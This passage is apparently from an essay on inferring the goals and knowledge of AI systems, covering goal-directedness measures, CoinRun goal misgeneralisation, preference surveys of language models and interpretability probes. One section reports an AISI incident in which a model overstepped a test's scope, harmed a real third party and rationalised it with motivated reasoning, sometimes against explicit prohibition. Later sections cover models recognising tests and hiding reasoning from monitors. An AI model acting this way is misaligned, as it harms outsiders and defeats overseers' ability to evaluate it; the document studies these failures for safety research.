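The test works well on the inefficient route to the blue balloon, because that balloon is hard to reach and getting there at all is good evidence of a goal. It does worse on random moves, where it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares only the two kinds of explanation. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance every time would have scored 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

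The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation scored 64.5 and an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, the agent's score fell to 30.3, making the agent explanation the better one. They accept this dependence and describe the answer as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

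A harder problem arises if the observer allows every possible program as a device. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so any agent is also a device, and its description as a device is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. This limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't apply to the time their agents spend planning, so it could make everything look like an agent. They therefore also proposed a larger penalty on complicated goals, and the observer has to decide how large to make it.

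### Changing the effects of an agent's actions

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, criticised this approach because it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it is not trying to stop anything. They also pointed out that a single choice between two options already has a very short description, which attributing a goal to the system cannot shorten.

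"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

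going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Now suppose experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way three times out of four, and give it enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese will start going left, while a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will keep going right.

The experimenters can also find out what the mouse values for its own sake. They could make the mouse's chance of getting the cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

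The same reasoning can reveal influence that designers did not intend. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers commonly build such a model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, those records would differ, and so would the model and the system's recommendations. By their test, the system may therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

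The proof that the procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and what they aim at needs strong assumptions. Experimenters must be able to change how each part of the situation depends on the others, and agents must always respond with the best available action. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find decisions but may also mistake other things for decisions. The assumption about best responses also excludes agents that act against their own goals. Without it, a mouse that hated cheese and always made the worst choice would produce the same test results as one that loved cheese and always made the best choice.

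The definition has an awkward result for trained systems. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers does count as one, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training by reward as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. A system that can learn while it runs may count as an agent by itself.

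The two tests can therefore disagree. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose a move without looking ahead. It is much easier to say that this part wants to win than to list its numerical parameters, so there is a strong case for describing it as an agent. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would keep playing as before until someone retrained it. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the goal of winning belongs to AlphaGo's training, not to this finished part.

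### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by degree, and their measure applies to a finished policy. It works as follows:

1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility function.
2. For each level of success that an agent could have at this goal, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence.
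3. Pick the policy from this set that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

For one decision between n actions, this gives

MEG = max over π′ of the average of [ln π′(a) − ln(1/n)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The average is over the actions the system takes, and π′(a) is the probability that a policy from step 2 gives to action a. That probability is proportional to e^(β × U(a)), where U(a) is the average utility of the action and β represents competence. The policy is random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is very large.

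Suppose that a mouse can go towards or away from some cheese, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that predicts this best also gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards it:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

random guessing: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

MEG ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, and doubling the utilities does not change the score.

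MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where wind can blow a system over a cliff on its way to a target. As they made the system's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score of the best policy for each target also fell as they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. A larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The system always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its route better than the goal they had given it.

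The measure compares a goal only with random choice, so the robot that always goes right would get the maximum score for wanting to reach its charger, as long as the charger stayed on the right. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a more flexible comparison between two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. The score is the probability of the observed policy under the first divided by its probability under the second, so it depends on how researchers choose to generate the policies.

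A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it, since a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice, but it would also classify a perverse agent that wants the cheese as one that avoids it.

Their measure also covers only the situations a system actually encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues think that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a system's true goals from others that merely fit its usual behaviour. Researchers also have to run many policies in the environment to compute the score, which may be impractical for large problems.

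Even then, the score depends on what researchers measure. If they allow goals about a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the problem Shah raised. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs. Researchers have to choose some effect of the text instead, such as what readers come to believe, and they may get a misleadingly low score if they choose the wrong one.

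## What experiments show about the goals of trained systems

A real trained system has behaved much like the imaginary robot that keeps going right after someone moves its charger. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it from the screen images. A network earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied too much for it to succeed by memorising moves, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

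The trained agent became good at reaching the coin. From its behaviour in training, an observer could say that it wanted the coin, wanted to reach the wall, or wanted to go as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still played skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for something other than what earned it rewards. The reward function was exactly what the researchers intended, so it was not the source of the failure. An observer who thought the agent wanted the coin would have described its behaviour in training correctly but mispredicted its behaviour in the test.

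### Telling one goal from another

How often an agent gets the coin is poor evidence of whether it wants the coin, because it may run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its behavior in one level was more revealing, because it reached the right-hand wall and jumped up and down against it indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained by another method, called ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation, although it got the coin in only 65.42% of levels overall.

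After the test with the moved coin, the agent's goal could still have been either to reach the wall or to go right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two by letting the agent pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The description "it wants to go right" therefore predicted its behaviour in a situation that neither training nor the first test had included.

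The network also included a critic, a component that estimated how much reward was coming. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The critic's estimates therefore fitted the goal of reaching the wall, even though the agent's moves fitted the goal of going right. Newell's agent has no parts that could fit different goals in this way. An observer who wants to predict what the agent will do should rely on its moves, because examining only the critic would lead the observer to ascribe the wrong goal.

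The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right might also be an elaborate habit and not a goal. Langosco and colleagues studied this distinction with the agents-and-devices test, which compares how well goals and fixed rules predict a path, with lower scores for a better fit. They used a small grid because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. One simulated policy walked to the place where its target used to be. It scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so the test classed it as an agent with the wrong goal. Another policy, which got lost when its starting point changed, scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so the device description fit slightly better. These results support the general distinction between goals and habits, but whether the CoinRun agent has a goal remains a matter of judgement.

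It is also unclear whether the agent knew about the coin at all. Trinh and Nguyen (2024, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking always improved performance, but agents whose decision to ask depended on their internal state asked only after they had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin. If so, it is misleading to say that the agent saw the coin and preferred to go right. Once the agent had learned to reach the end, the coin made no difference to its reward in training, so it did not need to learn what a coin was.

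### What more varied training changes

Dietterich's point that examples leave the learner several possible rules also applies here, and more varied examples can eliminate some of those rules. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

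Variety helps only with the differences that researchers think to include. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward function gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, since the two had always gone together in training. "The agent wants yellow things" is a fair summary of these trials, but someone would have to try other yellow objects to find out whether that description predicts anything.

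In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Langosco and colleagues described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". The phrase about chests seems to have been added to fit what the agent had done. A reader cannot tell from it when the agent will visit a chest, so the description is less useful for prediction than "go right".

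### Asking language models what they prefer

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Unlike the CoinRun agent, they can answer questions about their preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function. If the preferences do not fit one, the model may only be repeating opinions from its training data.

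The basic method is to make the model choose between two outcomes at a time, and then look for numbers that would explain the choices. A common way to do this assumes that the wider the gap between two utilities, the more reliably the model picks the better outcome:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

Suppose a model chooses a new library over a new park 73% of the time, and the park over a new car park 73% of the time. Each result implies a utility gap of about 1, so the gap between the library and the car park should be about 2, and the model should choose the library 88% of the time. If it chooses the car park more often than the library, no assignment of utilities fits all three results.

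A researcher can test a goal description by using it to predict choices that were not used to fit it. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, so a researcher could assign each outcome a number based on the model's choices in some of the pairs, then use those numbers to predict its choices in the rest. Fitting the numbers to every pair would only summarise the answers already collected. Gambles provide a harder test. If the model has a utility function of the kind decision theorists describe, the value it gives to an even chance of two outcomes should be halfway between its values for each.

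*Utility Engineering* found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable, and concluded that the models have value systems that nobody programmed. The growing coherence is evidence against the answers being just noise, but it can also come from the way researchers ask the questions. A model that has no preferences and always picks the first option would produce a perfect ranking if the questions always listed the library before the park and both before the car park. Reversing the order of each pair would reveal this.

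Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised this kind of doubt about surveys of language models' cultural values. They tested whether the answers reflect a stable property of a model or the survey's design, whether a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found significant limitations and called for systematic checks before anyone relies on such surveys. Because they studied cultural values, their results do not refute the findings about utilities, but they do mean that a consistent set of answers should survive changes of wording and order before anyone treats it as a set of goals.

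Even stable answers show only a model's stated preferences. A model might consistently answer that it would rather be slow than careless and still rush through its work.

### Whether a model tries as hard as it can

Another approach is to give a model a goal and see how fully the model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards its given goal. Unlike measures of how well a goal predicts a policy, this approach starts with a goal the researchers already know, because they assigned it. They want to separate effort from ability, which an ordinary test score combines.

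Suppose a model compares two bus fares correctly almost every time. When asked to find the cheapest of twenty journeys, it checks only five and picks the cheapest of those. It has failed at a task it had the ability to do. A weaker model that checks all twenty but makes some mistakes could get a worse result and still be more goal-directed.

Everitt and colleagues applied their definition to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, using four main tasks that require a model to combine several abilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The paper dates from April 2025 and the models tested are now several generations old, so current models may not fall short by as much.

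By Newell's principle, a model whose goal is to find the cheapest journey, and which knows that checking every fare will do it, should check every fare. The result does not match this prediction. Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as a matter of willingness to use a capability. But the model might also have failed to recognise that the capability was relevant, which Newell would treat as a problem of access. If the model was unwilling, an instruction to try harder might help, but if it overlooked the capability, it may need a reminder of what it can do.

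### A model that calls its own action harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Claude Mythos 5, a language model from the company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model acted against a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

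The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests a simple explanation, that it wanted to complete the exercise and had no wish to hurt anyone, but wrongly believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. In Newell's sense, this false belief counts as knowledge. The explanation predicts that the model will stop if it learns that the maintainer is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. When a model works on a long task, it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful act and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs the model carried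 on with the task while another program simulated the results, so that nothing reached the outside world. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, the model was more likely than not to answer that the action would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to take the action, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

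The simple explanation therefore fails. Another explanation could fit both the answers and the actions, but not the model's reasoning. Perhaps the model knew that the maintainer was real but cared only about finishing the task. It would then answer questions correctly because answering was a separate task, and it would pay more attention to a direct prohibition than to facts about who might suffer. But Mythos 5 often argued that the people it might hurt were simulated, and a model that did not mind hurting people would have no need to argue this.

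Or perhaps the model had the goal of avoiding harm but failed to use what it knew while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence for this. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went ahead contained explicit reasoning about harm. A direct question makes the model consider harm, but the task may not. But such a failure does not explain the runs in which a model considered the harm and continued anyway, or why the errors were all in the same direction.

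Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers called this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspected that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusions let them complete their tasks, though they described their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

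Motivated reasoning explains more of the evidence than the other accounts, but it makes the knowledge level harder to apply. If an agent's goals affect what it concludes from what it has seen, Newell's observer cannot work out what it knows without first knowing its goals. Someone who read the clarified summary would have concluded that the model knew the maintainer was real, which would have correctly predicted its answers but not its actions.

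A single set of goals and knowledge may not fit the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that the training meant to make the model behave well had carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, an observer would need one description of the model when it answers questions and another when it works on tasks. The answers also varied with the question. Several models continued even though they said that a real person would suffer harm, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them clearly said one thing and did another.

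### The same behaviour for different reasons

A description drawn from one incident might fit only that incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a security exercise and an unrelated third party. They recorded how often a model attempted the most serious kind of harmful action, and the main reason that each model's written reasoning gave for stopping short of it:

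| Model | Attempted the action | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

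The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic. The description "it will harm outsiders if that helps it finish the task" did predict how Mythos 5 behaved in new scenarios. The model attempted this in most of them, and when it did not, it usually cited practical difficulties.

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever made the attempt, so a count of harmful actions does not distinguish them. But if the reasons they wrote down are a fair guide, GPT-5.5 might take an easier opportunity and Opus 5.5 would not. Researchers could check this by removing the obstacles, much as Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the wall. Until they do, the only evidence for the difference is what the models wrote, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how to verify such statements.

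### When a system knows that it is being tested

A driver who passes a speed camera at the legal limit may want to obey the law or to avoid a fine. An observer who watches only at cameras cannot tell which, because a driver who knows the camera is there will act the same way with either goal. The same problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. That knowledge partly explains its behaviour, so an observer who ignores it may ascribe the wrong goal to the model.

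Suppose one model wants to avoid harm and behaves well 99% of the time wherever it is. Another wants only to pass tests. It behaves well 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time when it doesn't. After ten good results, the odds in favour of the first model change by these factors:

neither suspects a test: (0.99 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 930

both suspect a test: (0.99 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰ = 1

If they always suspect a test, then, no number of good results will help to tell them apart.

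AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. If the two imaginary models suspected a test that often, only about four in every hundred results could distinguish them. A hundred good results would then favour the harmless model by about 15 to 1.

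Suspicion of being tested may already have distorted comparisons between models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better goals rather than better detection of tests.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not one suspects a test. A model can have both, in which case its test results are still informative. Anthropic used evidence from inside the model to judge whether this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, and found strong signs of it in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier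 models. cheema objects that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which one would need to know to correct the test results for it.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse, because it believes that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% rate of harmful attempts may overstate what it would do elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had said that its target was simulated when the target was a real person. Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight.

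To detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, researchers mostly read its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports from AISI's December findings that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can solve a difficult problem without writing anything could presumably also work out that it is in a test, so the fact that it rarely states a suspicion is weak evidence that it has none.

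*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success in tests becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with bad goals may find it useful to appear helpful. The paper therefore combines tests of behaviour with an examination of what models represent internally.

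## Where the knowledge and goals of a language model are to be found

We can find a model's goals by examining its internal representations only if something inside the model corresponds to those goals. Newell expected that something always would. In his table of correspondences, he matched an agent's knowledge with symbol structures and the processes that use them. In a travel app, these are the timetable and the search routines, which programmers wrote, but nobody wrote the corresponding parts of a language model.

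A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay fixed. The activations change with every piece of text the model reads or writes.

### What could take the place of symbols

A language model runs on an ordinary computer, so its weights are a data structure and the program that multiplies and adds them is a process. Newell could have said that the two together represent everything the model knows. This is true, but it attributes all of the knowledge to the whole system, so a researcher still can't tell which of several billion weights have anything to do with what the model knows about buses.

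Patterns of numbers within the network are a more useful place to look for a model's knowledge and goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) distinguishes active beliefs from inactive ones. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although she isn't thinking about it. He suggests that in a network, active beliefs would be in the activations and inactive ones in the weights.

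### A proof that capable agents contain a model of the world

There is a mathematical reason to expect some such knowledge in a capable system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. They proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine a predictive model of its environment. By this they meant an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem assumes the following:

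- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. At least two actions are available, and the probabilities of their results never change.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment, and it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- A goal is a series of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series.
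- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The recovery procedure offers the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways, and records which way it chooses. For example, a robot might stand in front of a door that opens three times out of four when pushed. A researcher tells it either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than 60 times. A capable robot raises its right arm, but it raises its left if the researcher changes 60 to 90. It switches arms at about 75, which reveals the probability even if the robot cannot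 state it.

If an agent has a failure rate of 10% and goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a door like this is at most about 0.065. With goals of up to 401 steps, it is at most 0.032. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For such an agent, with goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.02.

The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its next action could be perfect at achieving them, yet we could learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

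They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about success. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents.

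The theorem counts against Brooks's hope that a robot could be generally capable without any model of the world. Even if the designers leave the model out, a robot that achieves enough long goals will have acquired one. Richens and colleagues did not claim that such an agent knows its environment in any deeper sense, or that it uses the model to plan. It is easier to call the model knowledge under Newell's definition, because an observer who ascribes it to the agent can roughly predict what the agent will do for each goal.

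But the model need not be a separate part of the agent. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would also work on a giant table, like Block's, that listed a good action for every goal and every history. The theorem therefore shows that whatever produces the choices contains the information, but it does not help locate it.

The theorem also does not determine the agent's goals, because the researcher supplies them. Planning starts from an environment and a goal and produces a policy, while inferring rewards starts from an environment and a policy and produces a goal. Richens and colleagues start from a policy and a goal and recover the environment. To apply this to a language model, the researcher has to assume that the model is trying to do the task in the prompt. A model with a further goal could still satisfy the theorem's conditions, as long as that goal did not interfere with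 the tasks.

Knowledge in Newell's sense can be false, and Richens and colleagues offer a variation that allows for this. If an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. This variation requires the researcher to assume from the start that the agent has a model.

### Reading a network's activity

To find out where a network holds a piece of information, researchers often use a probe, a simple reader that they train on the network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a network registers that a key is in a chest. They give it many short stories, record the activations x₁, x₂ and so on, and label each story according to whether the key is in the chest at the end. The usual kind of probe computes

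score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Training changes only the numbers w and b, and leaves the network as it was. If the probe then gives the right answer for new stories, the activations contain the information.

Chalmers describes several experiments of this kind. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) trained probes on a network that had processed text about a miniature world of keys and chests. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could identify from its activity which squares held black pieces and which held white ones.

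The main objection is that a network may contain information that it never uses. A tree's rings record dry summers, and a botanist can read them, but they do not guide the tree's growth. Richens and colleagues add that when a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, in the probe or partly in each. This is more of a worry with complicated probes, which can do more of the computation themselves.

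Researchers can answer the first objection by changing the activity and observing the effect. In the Othello experiment, they replaced the pattern for a black piece on one square with the pattern for a white piece. The network then made moves that suited a white piece there, so it was using the pattern that the probe had found.

An experiment on GPT-J, an early language model, resembles the technician's test of Block's machine. Chalmers reports that Meng and colleagues (2022) located the part of the model that was most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted it to produce "Rome". The altered model also generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. A similar change to Block's machine would have affected only one reply, so the case for a single state of belief that affects many actions is stronger for GPT-J.

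The claim is still weak, because the change did not spread to everything it should have. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could complete the sentence "Rome has a tower called", but the model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". This kind of editing also treated "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. At least in this early model, the edited state was something between an entry in a table and a human belief.

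These patterns function partly as symbols. The pattern for a square in Othello comes close to designating the square in Newell's sense, since it carries information about the square and affects the next move. Symbols also combine into expressions. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers discusses, trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name the network had linked to which country. Together the probes could identify that Greg lives in Italy. But the same units take part in many patterns at once, and nobody has shown that a network can copy and rearrange its patterns as freely as a program does its symbols.

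If the patterns are too unlike symbols to count, Newell's hypothesis is wrong in part, because the knowledge level would not always lie immediately above a symbol level, except in the trivial sense that a computer runs the network. His account of how to find the knowledge in the machine would also fail. His definition of knowledge would still hold, because it mentions only what an observer can ascribe and predict. Newell also accepted that a level can rest on different kinds of things, noting that some circuits run on fluids instead of electricity. Chalmers likewise holds that a system can have beliefs and desires without a "language of thought", an internal code with words and grammar.

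### From concepts to beliefs and desires

Chalmers calls his proposal propositional interpretability. It aims to work out from a system's internal processes what the system believes, wants and expects. Finding which concepts are active isn't enough, because a network that represents "bus" and "cancel" may be representing that the company has cancelled the bus or that it hasn't. Finding a complete statement isn't enough either, because the network might believe it, want it to be true, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

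The ideal result would be what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running record of these states. For a travel app built on a neural network, part of the log might read:

Goal: the owner arrives by nine
Judgement (90% likely): the 8:10 bus is cancelled
Goal: book a taxi
Action: book a taxi

A full log would be impossible for much the same reason that Newell thought no finite structure could hold an agent's knowledge. Anyone who believes that the bus is cancelled is also committed to "the bus is cancelled or it is snowing", and to endlessly many similar statements. Chalmers suggests recording only the active states, or the most important ones.

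He traces the project to two philosophers of the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, which is close to the position of Newell's observer. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about the person. Nobody has that much information about a human brain, but researchers can know every weight and activation in a network. They still need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a desire about one thing rather than another.

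Existing theories use two kinds of evidence: information (what normally causes a state) and use (what the state goes on to cause). Probes rely on information, while the Eiffel Tower experiment relied on use. Both kinds may require facts about the system's surroundings as well as its weights, as the travel app with last year's timetable showed.

Sparse autoencoders, the most productive recent method, have been better at finding concepts than beliefs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations of the first using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet. About 100 units were active at any moment, and just under half of the 34 million seemed to have an interpretable meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden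 Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own unit.

Another unit was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model had the goal of flattering anyone, or even the concept of flattery. A person can flatter others without ever thinking about flattery.

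Another reason goals are harder to find than beliefs is that researchers must train a probe on examples whose answers they already know. They know where the pieces are in a game of Othello, but to train a probe for goals they would need examples in which they already knew the network's goals. They could use goals assigned in the prompt, but the probe might then detect only what the prompt requested, and a model can represent a request without having the goal of fulfilling it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also reaches a weaker conclusion about desires. It argues that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

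Knowing a system's beliefs would still help an observer infer its goals. With a log of the commuter's beliefs, for example, an observer could tell whether she thinks the bus is fast or slow, but not whether she acts for or against her own goals. Chalmers's rule for identifying desires is roughly that a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. This rule assumes that the system acts to get what it wants, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed nobody can derive from behaviour.

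A more basic objection is that belief and desire may be the wrong categories for systems so unlike people. Chalmers is willing to refine these categories, and even to replace them with more general ones that would also cover a thermostat. But he thinks some notion of goals and models of the world will remain, because a list of computations would not explain why a system acted as it did.

### The network, the character or the conversation

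Anyone who kept a thought log for a chatbot would have to decide whose thoughts the log recorded, because one network may carry on millions of conversations at once and can play a pirate in one and a tax adviser in another.

Newell's agent keeps whatever it learns, which is a reason not to treat the network as the agent. If a user tells a chatbot about a bus strike, the chatbot can use this for the rest of the conversation, but the same network will normally know nothing about the strike in conversations with other people. If the network were the agent, we would have to say that it both knows and doesn't know about the strike.

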